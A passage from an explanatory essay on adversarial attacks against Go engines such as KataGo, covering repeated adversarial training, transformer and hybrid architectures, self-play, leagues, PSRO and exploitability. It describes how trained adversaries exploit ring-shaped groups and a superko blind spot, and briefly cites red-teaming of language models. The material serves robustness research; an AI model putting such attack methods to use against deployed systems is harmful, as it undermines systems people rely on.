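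Attacks also transferred better in one direction than the other. The ninth adversary won 66% of games at 256 visits against the December 2023 seeded network, which it had never trained against. The ring adversary trained against that network won 5% of games against the ninth victim.

Repeated rounds did better in both comparisons, but neither is conclusive, because the networks have different designs and an attack's success depends partly on luck in training. A lucky find like the bigger-ring attack might beat the ninth victim much more often than any attack has so far.

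### What it cost

Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Without the ninth attack, which was only a test, the ratio is about 15 to 1. The victim can learn to beat a known attack in days, but finding the next one takes months of GPU time.

In round 4, the adversary moved straight from a half-trained victim to the finished one with 64 visits, and won only 3% of its games. Tseng and colleagues eventually went back to a victim with 4 visits and increased the number from there. They suspect that starting this way would have saved 420 GPU-days.

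They also say that the ninth adversary took 26% as much compute as its victim. This differs from the 18 to 1 ratio because the 26% covers all the compute behind each side. The adversary's total includes the original adversary it started from, and the victim's includes KataGo's original training and all the adversaries it trained against. The 18 to 1 ratio compares only the two parts of the repair.

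The repair also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the ninth victim, a gap that Tseng and colleagues put at 107 Elo points. The ninth victim is still far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues had expected some loss and were more willing than Wu to accept it.

It isn't clear how much of the loss came from learning to resist attacks. To keep the software simple, the team trained under only one set of rules and turned off several features of KataGo's usual self-play, including handicap games, which may also have contributed. A control network trained with the same settings and no adversary would have separated the two causes, but the team doesn't report one.

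### Too few attacks, or a learner that memorises?

Early in 2023, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that adversarial training could fix. Or it might misjudge so many kinds of position that someone could always train a new adversary to beat it, however many problems its developers fixed. Nine rounds of adversarial training ruled out the most hopeful version of the first possibility, but they don't establish the second.

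One reason is that the victim learned very little in several of the nine rounds. From round 5 onwards, attack training was so slow that the team no longer expected it to progress to victims with deep search. The adversaries from rounds 5 to 8 trained against victims with at most 64 visits, and at most 16 in two of those rounds. Each round's adversary then posed little threat to the next victim trained against it. Tseng and colleagues doubt that training against such weak adversaries is useful.

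Results against an attack from outside the rounds fit this explanation. The victims never trained against the ring adversary that was trained on KataGo's seeded networks, yet they steadily improved against it up to round 4, then stopped improving. The first four victims had trained against the original adversary and the first three new ones, all of which had progressed in training to victims with at least 256 visits. The lessons from these strong attacks evidently carried over to the ring attack, and progress stopped at about the time the attacks used in training became weak.

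The attacks also lacked variety. Each adversary started from the previous one, and once it was winning, its training gave it little incentive to find other kinds of ring, as Wu had noted of adversaries in general. The victim trained against only the latest adversary. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) reports the same problem with language models. Attackers trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks until the researchers added many different defenders.

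On the other hand, a learner that had learned why rings die should not have needed this much variety, and the ninth victim had faced nine adversaries before it lost to the four-stone diamond. Still, it does more than memorise, since it beats the old adversaries in games it has never seen and resists at least one attack from outside its training. It seems to generalise from each attack to similar ones, but not to rings as a whole.

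If the victims were getting closer to a general understanding, each new attack should have taken more compute than the last. There is some sign of this when the victim searches deeply. The first two adversaries worked up to victims with 1,024 visits in 238 and 439 GPU-days, while the ninth took 1,005 GPU-days to reach victims with 512 visits. But the ninth had to win 90% of its games before the last increase in visits, compared with 75% for the first two. The team had also changed its settings, which made the victims play more strongly during attack training.

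When the victim uses less search, the compute needed to exploit it doesn't seem to have risen at all. The atari adversary was winning more than 60% of its games against the ninth victim at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, including the training of the early adversary it started from. The original adversary needed more GPU-days than that to learn to exploit KataGo before anyone had tried to repair it.

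## Does a different network architecture remove the weakness?

Seeded positions and repeated rounds of attack changed KataGo's training data but not its network's convolutional design, which was an obvious possible cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues list six engines that the ring attack beats. Four use convolutional networks, and the other two, Golaxy and FineArt, probably do too, though their code is not public. A shared cause is more likely than six separate faults that happen to look the same.

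### What attention does differently

A convolutional layer mixes information only between neighbouring points:

$$y_i = \sum_{d} W_d\,x_{i+d}$$

Here $x$ holds the layer's input numbers, $y_i$ is the result at point $i$, and $d$ runs over the nine places in a three-by-three square called the kernel. Training sets the weights $W_d$, which are the same at every point and in every board position. Information takes 18 such layers to cross the board.

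A transformer uses attention instead, which lets every point draw on all 361 points at once:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{361} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m} e^{q_i\cdot k_m}}$$

The layer computes three lists of numbers at each point. The list $v_j$ contains the information that other points can receive from point $j$. The weight $a_{ij}$ determines how much of it reaches point $i$, and is large when the lists $q_i$ and $k_j$ match. The weights therefore change with the board position, and information can cross the board in a single layer.

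If networks misjudge rings because they count the same liberties repeatedly, attention ought to help, because each liberty appears only once in its weighted sum, however many routes connect it to a stone. The weights add up to one, so the result is an average rather than a total, but a network can still use it to count. If attention from a stone puts equal weight on each of its group's $n$ liberties and on one fixed reference point, the reference point gets a weight of $1/(n+1)$, from which later layers can work out $n$. With five liberties, that weight is one sixth whether the group forms a ring or a line.

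Working out which liberties belong to the group is harder, because attention compares the contents of two points and not what lies between them. A transformer could first pass a label from stone to stone, which works even on a ring because a label that arrives twice is still the same label. But it could also learn to pass running totals, as Wu suspects convolutional networks do, and these can count the same liberties twice on a ring. Attention makes a correct method easier to build, but the network may not learn it in training.

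By 2023 the team behind the original attack had tried a smaller change, training convolutional networks with larger kernels. A five-by-five kernel carries information two points per layer, so information can cross the board in nine layers. The larger kernels did not improve the networks' judgement of rings. This was only weak evidence that convolution was not the cause, because a network with larger kernels may still tend to process nearby points before distant ones. The team had also trained these networks on KataGo's old self-play games, in which endangered rings were rare and the moves came from searches guided by ordinary convolutional networks, so even a much better design might have learned to misjudge rings from them.

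### A transformer trained on its own games

Tseng and colleagues avoided this problem by training a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images, from scratch. They followed KataGo's training method closely but replaced the convolutional part of the network. The new network played all its own training games. It had 16 layers and trained for 563 GPU-days, about 2.6% of the compute used to train KataGo's 2022 network.

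The transformer was slower to train than a convolutional engine, and weaker when both used the same computing per move. It needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of the best humans. *Vision transformer*, a page on the attackers' project site, gives it a rating of 3877 at that setting on the scale of goratings.org, which rates professionals. On the KGS server, the transformer ranked among the top players and beat several KataGo bots. With 65,536 visits, it beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang by 12 points and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional.

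This engine, trained without hand-picked positions, lost to Li's Flying Dagger. It made its worst opening mistakes at moves 34, 36 and 38, and by move 61 Li had a considerable advantage. In the second game, it gave him a chance to play the same opening at move 11, but he declined. One loss is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that a new architecture can make up for leaving those positions out of training.

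The transformer was also vulnerable to rings. With no further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer playing at 512 visits, close to the 3.5% it won against ELF OpenGo. The transformer plays below its professional level with so few visits, but the adversary is still far too weak to beat it by ordinary Go. In four sample wins on the project site, the adversary won by between 86.5 and 130.5 points.

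Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the transformer for about 409 more GPU-days, and it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. At the same visit count, the best known attacks won 56% of games against the seeded KataGo network and 42% against the adversarially trained one. But those two networks had trained on rings, and for far longer than the transformer.

The retrained adversary tends to fill the board with stones and build small groups inside the ring. In one game that *Vision transformer* describes, the adversary had its inside group ready by move 49, and the transformer closed the ring around it at move 248. Seven moves later the transformer captured the inside group, as a human would to defend the ring. The adversary then built a second group in the space this left empty. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and it lost the ring at move 335. Capturing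 the first group therefore doesn't show that the transformer had detected the danger, since it failed to deal with the same danger the second time.

Pelrine also beat the transformer himself, at 65,536 visits. He set up a loosely surrounded square of stones by move 56, then slowly surrounded the engine's stones from outside. He gave his own outer groups plenty of liberties, so the engine could save its ring only by detecting the danger early. From about move 176 he filled the ring's liberties and pressured the engine into making the last connections that closed it. The ring was lost after move 208, and the transformer later resigned.

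The transformer misevaluates rings even on 11×11 boards, which are slightly smaller than any on which the original adversary managed to build one against KataGo. A convolutional network needs only ten layers to carry information across a board that size, and attention needs one, so the transformer's errors can't come from information failing to reach the far side.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how much compute it would take to attack a well-trained transformer. Including the original adversary's training, the attack used 4.7 times as much compute as the transformer's training. The new training alone used nearly three quarters as much compute as the transformer's training. These ratios are far higher than for the attacks on KataGo, mostly because the transformer had trained so briefly.

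Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional architectures are not the cause of the weakness. Their experiment shows that an engine can acquire the weakness without using a convolutional network or learning from games played by one. But convolution could still make the weakness worse. To measure that, they would have had to attack a convolutional network that had trained on its own games for as long as the non-convolutional one, and they attacked no such network.

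### Mixing convolution and attention

Ju and colleagues compared networks of the same size, trained the same way. Their design, ResTNet, places transformer blocks between convolutional ones, so that convolution can handle local fights while attention gathers information from the rest of the board.

They first tested 11 arrangements of six blocks on the small 9×9 board. Each network trained on a million self-play games and then played 2,000 games against four early KataGo networks, with two seconds of thinking time. The table shows five of the arrangements, with C for a convolutional block and T for a transformer block.

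| Order of blocks | Time per evaluation | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCCCCC | 3.1 ms | 54.6% |
| CCCCCT | 3.7 ms | 56.0% |
| CCTCCT | 4.6 ms | 60.8% |
| TCCCCT | 4.6 ms | 43.9% |
| TTTTTT | 8.1 ms | 39.9% |

The order of the blocks mattered. CCTCCT and TCCCCT contain the same blocks and take the same time, but their win rates differ by 17 points. Ju and colleagues think a network has to work out local patterns before it can make good use of distant ones. The pure transformer was also at a disadvantage because it took more than two and a half times as long per evaluation as the convolutional network, so it could search far fewer positions in two seconds.

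The two full-board networks learned from human games and had ten blocks each. One was purely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks among seven convolutional ones. The mixed network won 60.9% of its games against early KataGo networks, and the convolutional one won 53.6%.

The mixed network evaluated rings more accurately and also defended them better. Ju and colleagues took 24 positions from the adversary's games, each with a ring already on the board, and had the original adversary play 30 games from each. The adversary succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one.

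Ladders also cross large parts of the board, so attention should help with them too. To test this, the team froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict, from the network's internal numbers, whether a chased chain would escape. The predictions were right for 80.0% of ladders with the mixed network and 59.2% with the convolutional one. This test measures how much information about ladders each network contains, not how well it plays them. The mixed network still falls well short of KataGo's hand-written code, which reads basic ladders exactly.

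The team also plotted which points the mixed network attends to. On one map, a single point attends only to white stones that survive to the end of the game, though they are scattered across the board. That fits the idea that attention helps the network predict which groups will live. However, the team chose this map from many, and it doesn't show how the network evaluates a ring.

The convolutional network's shallowness may explain part of the improvement. Each of its ten blocks has two convolutional layers, so the network can carry information a distance of about 20 points. That is just enough to cross the board but too little to go all the way around a large ring. KataGo's 2022 network had 40 blocks and still misjudged rings. Adding a few transformer blocks to a network that deep might help much less.

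### Why the two results differ

The vision transformer lost 78% of its games and ResTNet lost about 24%, but the two faced very different tests.

| | Vision transformer | ResTNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training games | Its own self-play | A million human games |
| Fixed attack | 2.5% at 512 visits, from an empty board | 23.9%, from positions with a ring |
| Adaptive attack | 78% at 65,536 visits | None tried |
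| Matched convolutional network | None | 70.4% under the same fixed attack |

The original adversary was trained to beat KataGo and never trained against ResTNet. But every game began with a ring already on the board, which helped the adversary because building one is a large part of the difficulty against an unfamiliar engine. So ResTNet's 23.9% can't be compared with the transformer's 2.5% either.

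A good result against a fixed attack is weak evidence that a network is robust. KataGo's seeded networks resisted the original adversary until it was trained against them. ResTNet lost almost a quarter of its games to an adversary that had not been trained against it. It would probably lose many more to one that had, though perhaps fewer than a convolutional network of the same size would.

### KataGo's own transformers

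KataGo's May 2026 release added experimental support for training transformers, although the engine could not yet run them (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026). In July, the strongest network with a reliable rating on KataGo's training site was still convolutional.

KataGo's first official release that could run transformers came out on 29 July. Its developers described the new networks as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". They uploaded the first transformers to the main training run on 25 August, and a transformer has since become the strongest reliably rated network. In September they said training issues were probably still holding the transformers back. The low playing strength of the 2024 vision transformer was therefore not a general limit of transformers in Go.

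It is unknown whether these networks evaluate rings more accurately. There is no known published test of them on rings, and no adversary is known to have been trained against them.

The new transformer networks almost certainly trained on seeded ring positions, which the main run has included since December 2022. The name of each network in that run includes the amount of data it trained on. This was about 5.9 billion rows for the latest convolutional network in July and 6.5 billion for the leading transformer, which suggests that both belong to the same run. The developers haven't said how many ring positions the transformers trained on.

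The first transformers also learned mainly from games played by convolutional networks, because the run switched its self-play to transformers only after they had been trained. The test of larger kernels had the same flaw. If KataGo's transformers misjudge rings, they may have learned the error from those older games, and if they judge rings well, the seeded positions may be the reason. To separate the effects of architecture and training data, someone could train a convolutional network and a transformer on their own games, each once with seeded rings and once without, and then train a fresh adversary against all four.

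### Designs that might still work

Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would remove the weakness. Depth could matter because working out which stones are connected takes several steps, and their network had only 16 layers for this and all its other computation.

A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly, so it could follow a ring stone by stone for as many steps as necessary. More steps would not help if the network only passed running totals from stone to stone, because the totals would keep growing as they went around the ring.

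A recurrent network could also carry its conclusions from one move to the next, which Wu thinks is a large part of why humans defend rings so reliably. KataGo has had a limited form of this memory since October 2025, as an experimental search option. If a user steps forward through a game until the engine finds a move it had missed, and then steps back, the engine is far more likely to find that move from the earlier position. This helps someone reviewing a lost game, but it would not save a ring during play, when the engine can't go back.

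A graph network could treat each chain as a single item with one list of liberties, so it could not count a liberty twice within a chain. But a ring often consists of several chains, and the links between them would still form a loop. Someone would also have to write the code that merges stones into chains, so the repair would rely partly on hand-written input. No one seems to have built a strong Go engine with either a recurrent or a graph network and then trained an adversary against it.

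## Is self-play itself at fault, and would other training opponents help?

After the transformer also lost its ring-shaped groups, one remaining possible cause was self-play, the training method all these engines share. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. The engine can then settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on ring-shaped ones.

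Self-play shows that a ring can die only if one copy surrounds it and fills its liberties. But both copies use the same network, so the copy that should attack also rates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere. The ring survives, and training on the game reinforces that rating.

Go players raised this possibility early. In *Elf teaches us how to play the black hole vs LeelaZero*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, one member recalls warning of "self reinforcing blind spots" long before. Another answers that people used to worry about self-play reaching a plateau, until AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, decisively beat the top professionals. Both had a point, because an engine can keep getting stronger on average without fixing a mistake that goes unpunished in its own games.

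Self-play can't be the whole explanation. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games also misjudged rings, and large rings are rare in both human and self-play games. But people who learn the exploit will use it against each other, while a copy of the engine has to discover it using a network that misjudges rings.

### Exploitability and going in circles

Game theorists have a measure for how badly a strategy can fail. Its exploitability is how much worse it does against its best opponent than an optimal strategy would do against its own best opponent. If $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average result of strategy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, and $\pi^*$ is optimal, then

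$$E(\pi) = \min_{\sigma} u(\pi^*,\sigma) - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, a player who chooses each move with equal probability averages 0 against everyone. A player who always chooses rock averages −1 against one who always chooses paper, so always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts with rock and repeatedly learns to beat its own latest version. It switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Every version is as exploitable as the first, even though always beating the previous version looks like steady progress.

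According to KataGo's training site, the project rates its networks in games against a variety of other networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but the ratings may still be slightly inflated because the networks play only other KataGo networks.

The nine rounds of adversarial training don't look like a rock-paper-scissors cycle, because each side could generally still beat its old opponents. The victims lost to rings they had not faced before. However, their training data included games from every earlier round, which may have prevented such a cycle.

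Such a cycle could also arise from a limited network. One commenter on the original attack imagined a network that can't learn about rings in general and only learns to avoid them in the corner where the latest attacker builds them. When the attacker moves to the next corner, the network learns to avoid rings there and forgets about the previous corner, so the cycle never ends. Keeping all the old attackers as opponents would stop the cycle, but the network would still have no defence against a ring in the centre.

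### What unlimited search would guarantee

Go should be easier than rock-paper-scissors, because an optimal player doesn't need to be unpredictable. The players take turns, both see the whole board, and superko makes every game end. In principle, someone could work backwards from the finished games to find every winning position. A position is winning for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent. Anyone who always chose such a move would win from every winning position, even against an opponent who knew the strategy in advance.

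A search like KataGo's would find this strategy with unlimited visits. The bonus for a neglected move keeps growing until the search tries it, provided the policy head gives every move some probability. Eventually the search follows every important line to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result and the value head's estimate is no longer needed.

No practical search gets near that point. KataGo's last chance to save a ring can come eight or more moves before the capture. With 100 legal moves at each turn, there are $10^{16}$ sequences of eight moves. That is ten million times the billion visits that failed to save KataGo in Wang and colleagues' tests.

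The search can skip nearly all of these sequences if the network directs it to the right ones. In late 2022, a poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* argued that the network needs only a roughly right idea of a concept, and that search will then "fill in all the gaps and cracks". Seeding partly confirmed this, but the bigger-ring attack still beat a seeded network that searched deeply. Either the network's idea of rings was still too poor, or the gaps were too wide for search to fill.

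Exact exploitability is also too strict a measure for Go engines. If an engine makes one mistake that changes the result, and an opponent can steer every game towards it, the engine loses every game. A perfect player would presumably beat all current engines this way, even if they handled rings perfectly. It is more useful to ask how much effort it takes to find an opponent that wins.

Timbers and colleagues addressed this in *Approximate exploitability* (2022). Nobody can calculate the best opponent in a large game, so they trained an opponent against a fixed player, using a tree search that takes the fixed player's behaviour into account. They applied the method to several two-player games, with AlphaZero-style engines among the fixed players. The trained opponent's results give a lower bound on how exploitable the fixed player is, since a better opponent might exploit it more. Wang and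 colleagues ran the same kind of test with their adversary on a full-size board.

### Leagues and populations of opponents

The best-known alternative to plain self-play is the league that DeepMind built in 2019 for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Different armies in StarCraft counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do. The league had three main agents, one for each of the game's factions. They played about a third of their games against themselves and most of the others against past members of the league. Three "main exploiters" trained only to beat the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the whole league. The exploiters were there to expose flaws that the main agents could then correct through training, so they didn't have to be good all-round players.

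In Go, a main exploiter would be an adversary like Wang and colleagues', so a league could find the ring attack without human help. But training ten exploiters, each with as much compute as the original adversary, would take about as much compute as the whole training of KataGo's 2022 network. AlphaStar's league also restarted its exploiters regularly to keep them varied. An early restart could have stopped the original adversary before its ring attack worked, because it struggled against KataGo's search for most of its training.

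AlphaStar's league ran for 44 days and used 32 Google TPU chips for each of its 12 learners. The main agents finished above 99.8% of ranked human players. This is strong evidence of average skill but weak evidence about exploitability, because AlphaStar played anonymously on the public server and its opponents couldn't practise against a frozen copy.

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), Czempin and Gleave trained a victim agent against a population of opponents, then measured how long a new adversary had to train to beat it. Training against a population made the victim harder to exploit, and larger populations were associated with more robust victims. But both test games were very simple compared with Go.

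Training against other Go engines would be an easier way to add variety, and it could expose some weaknesses in the opening. A message in *CGOS source on github*, a thread on a computer-Go mailing list, describes a sharp corner sequence in which a bot may or may not reach a blind spot depending on its opponent, because different bots favor different moves. The message also explains that adding random moves helps less than one might expect, because a bot can favor a wrong line so strongly that reasonable amounts of randomness don't change its choice. Other engines would help much less with rings, because they misjudge rings too and wouldn't attack them at the right time.

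Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a more systematic way to build a population (Lanctot and colleagues introduced it in 2017). In rock-paper-scissors it works like this:

1. The population contains only rock. The best reply is paper, which joins the population.
2. Between rock and paper, the optimal choice is always paper. The best reply to that is scissors, which also joins.
3. With all three in the population, the optimal mixture is a third of each. No reply beats this mixture, so the process stops.

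Plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies forever because it doesn't retain its old versions as opponents. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keeps them, assigns each a weight, and trains a new player to beat the weighted mixture. In Go, the best reply to KataGo is an adversary, so the cyclic attack could join the population in the first round. The mixture would then have to include players that beat the attack, and the next adversary would have to beat them all.

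PSRO is hard to apply to Go because each best reply requires its own long training run, and the result may be far from the best. PSRO also needs matches between every pair of players to set the weights. Lanctot and colleagues tested it on a tiny form of poker and simple grid games. The nine-round experiment used a simplified relative of PSRO in which all the games reserved for the adversary were played against the latest attack.

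### Learning that is supposed to settle down

DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, deals with cycling without a large population. It plays Stratego, a board game in which the players can't see which pieces their opponent has. During training, each player has a reference strategy and pays a penalty for moving away from it. If a player chooses move $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the opponent chooses $b$ with probability $\sigma(b)$, the usual reward $r$ becomes

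$$r' = r - \eta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \eta \log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. In rock-paper-scissors, if the reference plays each move a third of the time, always playing rock costs $\eta \log 3$ per game. With the penalty in place, learning settles on a strategy instead of circling. That strategy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats until the reference hardly changes.

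In simple games, this process provably approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In full-size Stratego, DeepNash won 84% of its games against human experts and reached the all-time top three on the Gravon site. Tseng and colleagues point out that Stratego's game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so Go's size alone doesn't rule the method out. But games against people don't test how DeepNash would fare against an adversary that had trained for months on a frozen copy of it.

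*GARIP* (2026) reports tests on games much smaller than Go, in which each finished player is frozen and a fresh opponent is trained against it. In the Coin Game, a standard two-player test, DeepNash's learning method scored −11.07 on a scale where lower is harder to exploit. A variant whose reference is a running average scored −11.29, and a method with a fixed reference scored +7.83. Plain self-play was the hardest to exploit in another game, where it doesn't cycle through strategies, and fresh opponents won only about 25% of the time.

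Whether DeepNash's method would help in Go therefore depends on why self-play fails there. The method is promising if the problem is cycling. But if ring positions are missing from the games, neither a penalty for changing strategy nor some randomness in play will supply them. If an attack needs 20 moves that an ordinary player would each choose one time in ten, self-play would produce the whole series by chance once in $10^{20}$ attempts. An adversary learns the series because its training rewards the complete plan.

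In 2024, Tseng and colleagues proposed PSRO and DeepNash's method as ways to make a Go engine robust, but tested neither. No one seems to have tried either, or an AlphaStar-style league, on full-size Go.

### Searching for weak positions

A program could also keep the same training opponent and look for troublesome positions. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an earlier method, Go-Exploit, that starts self-play games from an archive of positions so that they explore beyond the usual openings. Go-Exploit learned faster than standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. It needs no hand-picked positions, but the archive comes from the engine's own play, which rarely produces large rings. The adversary also couldn't build its rings on boards smaller than 12×12, so the 9×9 results don't show whether the method would reveal them.

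Relearning from stored games has the same limit. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) trains a program on the full 19×19 board this way, but the stored games still come from self-play.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses a method called MADRID to search for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays a football video game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. For each cell, it stores the starting situation with the highest estimated regret, which is how much better a reference player does than TiZero. It then makes a small change to a stored situation and keeps the new version if the estimated regret has gone up. Repeating this with several reference players produces a map of many different mistakes, including one that involves the offside rule.

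This addresses Wu's observation that adversaries find one or two kinds of ring and then stop exploring. A Go version could keep the worst position for each combination of ring size, eye size and number of liberties. But someone would have to choose those features, and nobody would choose ring size unless they already suspected that rings were a weakness. More neutral features, such as the size of the largest group, would require less knowledge but a longer search. The reference player is an even bigger obstacle. An older KataGo network would misjudge the ring too, so the regret would stay near zero. An adversary would make a better reference, but someone would have to train one first.

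Samvelyan also presents MAESTRO, which trains a player instead of only diagnosing it. MAESTRO keeps a population of opponents and, for each, a store of environments where the learner did badly. It picks the opponent and environment together, because an environment may be hard only against a particular opponent. The same is true of rings, which are dangerous only when the opponent knows how to attack them. Samvelyan tested MAESTRO on laser-tag and car-racing games.

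Tseng and colleagues also suggest latent adversarial training, which changes the numbers inside a network until the network makes a mistake, then trains it to give the right answer anyway. This doesn't require finding an input that causes the mistake, so it could save much of the time that attacks took in the nine rounds. In Go, the developers would still have to know the right answer, and some of the changes might not correspond to any possible board position.

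### Updating the engine during an attack

All these methods try to finish repairing the engine before it meets an attacker. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the engine continually while an adversary is learning to exploit it. This could work because defending against a known attack takes little compute, so the engine could keep changing during the months an adversary might need to practise.

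This works only if the defender controls access to the engine. The owner of a closed engine could watch for players who repeatedly built strange rings, then train on their games. KataGo's developers can't do that, since anyone can download a network and attack a private copy that never changes. Updates would also come too late for the first victims of an attack prepared elsewhere.

### Replacing KataGo's hand-picked positions

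Wu began adding hand-picked positions, but a forum member who had read his comments on KataGo's GitHub page understood that he was still looking for a better solution. Wu had given his views and described his hopes of solving the problem in two discussions there, which began on 27 November and 16 December 2022 and are mentioned in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*. The earlier discussion grew out of the adversary paper and people's attempts to copy its attacks.

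Forum members suggested building the adversary into KataGo's training. One proposed that the system automatically create a new adversary each time the engine learned to handle an attack, to find the next one. Another agreed but expected this to take a great deal of computation, which the nine-round experiment later confirmed.

KataGo's training data changed in a different way in April 2025, when self-play began recording the predicted win rate and score after each move the search examined, according to *New Training Data Gen, Metal Support, Many Bugfixes* (2025), the notes for version 1.16.0. The developers collected these numbers for research, and networks didn't use them at first. From May 2025, the training run accepted games only from version 1.16.0 or later so that all new data would include them.

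A network trained on these numbers could estimate how good each move is before the search tries it. That might help with rings, where the seeded networks were often slow to try the right move. But the numbers come from KataGo's own search in its own games. If the search wrongly rates a ring as safe, the new data will contain that mistake for every move the search examined.

KataGo's developers also have a tool, corrected in June 2025, that turns opening books into starting positions for training. KataGo's published 9×9 books come from its own analysis, so the tool could supply positions without anyone picking them by hand. However, books concentrate on good moves, and the ring attack starts with bad ones. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview adapted from a podcast, Wu still includes circular groups among the problems he discusses.

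## Can weaknesses be repaired one at a time until none are left?

Wu suggested in late 2022 that KataGo's weaknesses might be repaired one at a time. Image classifiers have a fault that nobody has managed to remove this way. Faint noise added to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and training on that noise leaves the classifier just as vulnerable to slightly different noise of the same kind. By contrast, Wu pointed out in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, every attack on KataGo so far had fallen into a category that Go players could name: passing, groups with few liberties, and rings. A network might be able to learn these one by one until nothing obvious was left. It wouldn't have to judge every ring correctly, because search could make up for a roughly correct judgement.

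Others were less hopeful when they discussed the ring attack online in 2023. The pseudonymous writer Gwern compared repairing the engine to squeezing a balloon, since training might stop one exploit but move the weakness elsewhere. Another commenter called the attack a curiosity and expected new training to solve the problem. In reply, the AI researcher Vojta Kovarik agreed that a Go engine can have only finitely many weaknesses, but asked how anyone could be confident that rings were the last. Hardly anyone has a reason to look for more. Kovarik doubted that the optimists would bet at thousand-to-one odds that researchers would find no new exploit in 50 person-years of searching, and challenged them to predict which systems would no longer have such weaknesses. Kovarik thought many people in 2015 would have predicted that a vastly superhuman Go engine would have none.

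### What happened to the list

Kovarik was right that the ring exploit wasn't the last. Within a year, Tseng and colleagues published the two-stone gift, an exploit that doesn't involve rings.

The gift does fit Wu's idea of a list, because Go players can say exactly what the engine gets wrong. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Shapes like the gift also come up in ordinary games, where they are harmless because the moves came in a different order. When Wu changed the superko rule in the attack positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralised from the harmless cases.

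Finding only one new kind of weakness in a year and a half may not mean that the list is short, because most of the search started from a known attack. Tseng and colleagues list 16 adversaries that came after the original, counting one for each of the nine rounds of adversarial training, and 15 of them win by capturing rings. But 14 of the 16 started from an adversary that already captured rings, so little in their training pushed them toward a different attack. The other two started from a version that did not yet rely on rings. One of them learned the gift attack, and the other learned to capture rings.

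The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, shows how little can be concluded from this. It estimates the chance that the next exploit found will be of a new kind as the share of exploits found so far that are the only one of their kind. That share is one in 16, or about 6%, for all 16 adversaries, and 100% for the two that started without rings. The first figure treats the 14 related runs as independent searches, and the second is based on only two runs.

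The length of the list also depends on what counts as one item. To a Go player, "rings" is one item. The features that Wu listed in 2024 allow a rough count of the cases. Suppose there are three sizes of ring and five kinds of eye (none, or a large or small one that is either ordinary or of the two-headed-dragon type). The ring may be solid or loosely connected, and the group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing against an outside group, making eyes, or both. There may or may not be a ko, protective moves that the attacker has to make first, or a second ring inside. That makes

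$$3 \times 5 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 2{,}160$$

combinations, before anyone counts liberties. The nine rounds took about 600 GPU-days each. At that rate, one round per combination would take 60 times as much compute as KataGo's 2022 network took to train. The network does learn something about neighbouring cases from each one, so it wouldn't need a round for all of them, but nobody knows how many it would need.

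With rings, KataGo has behaved rather like the image classifiers that Wu contrasted it with. Training on some rings left it vulnerable to others that look much the same to a person. Wu's other premise, that search would fill the gaps, held for the gift attack and for two of the ring attacks on the ninth victim, but the strongest ring attacks still won about half their games against deep search. No published defence has withstood an adversary trained against it.

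Gwern's balloon analogy, in which repairing a weakness in one place pushes it to another, doesn't fit the evidence very well either. If it were right, a new attack should work only on the repaired engine. But the ninth adversary also beat the victims from every earlier round, the bigger-ring attack worked on a KataGo network from before the latest repair, and older networks misjudge the gift too. These weaknesses were already there, and the repairs only gave attackers a reason to look for them. Gwern had also suspected that convolutions were the underlying cause, but conceded in 2024 that this looked wrong, because the transformer had lost to a ring attack as well.

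*Beyond the Board* reports that attacks on the defended engines took more training compute than the attack on the undefended one, which might mean weaknesses are running out. However, most of the compute behind the bigger-ring attack had gone into training earlier adversaries, and an attacker who can download those doesn't have to train them again.

People might be able to add to the list without waiting for an attacker. One commenter in the 2023 discussion guessed that rings would be among the first thousand ideas Go players came up with. If each idea took a week to test, 100 players could test them all in ten weeks. Gwern replied that players had used strong open-source engines for years without finding the exploit, and that automated searches of old, well-tested software often find faults that every human reviewer had missed. But people had already noticed that engines misjudge rings,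 and only didn't know how to make one appear. A defender doesn't need to know that, because a misjudged position is enough to start adding similar ones to the training.

### Are Go networks too small?

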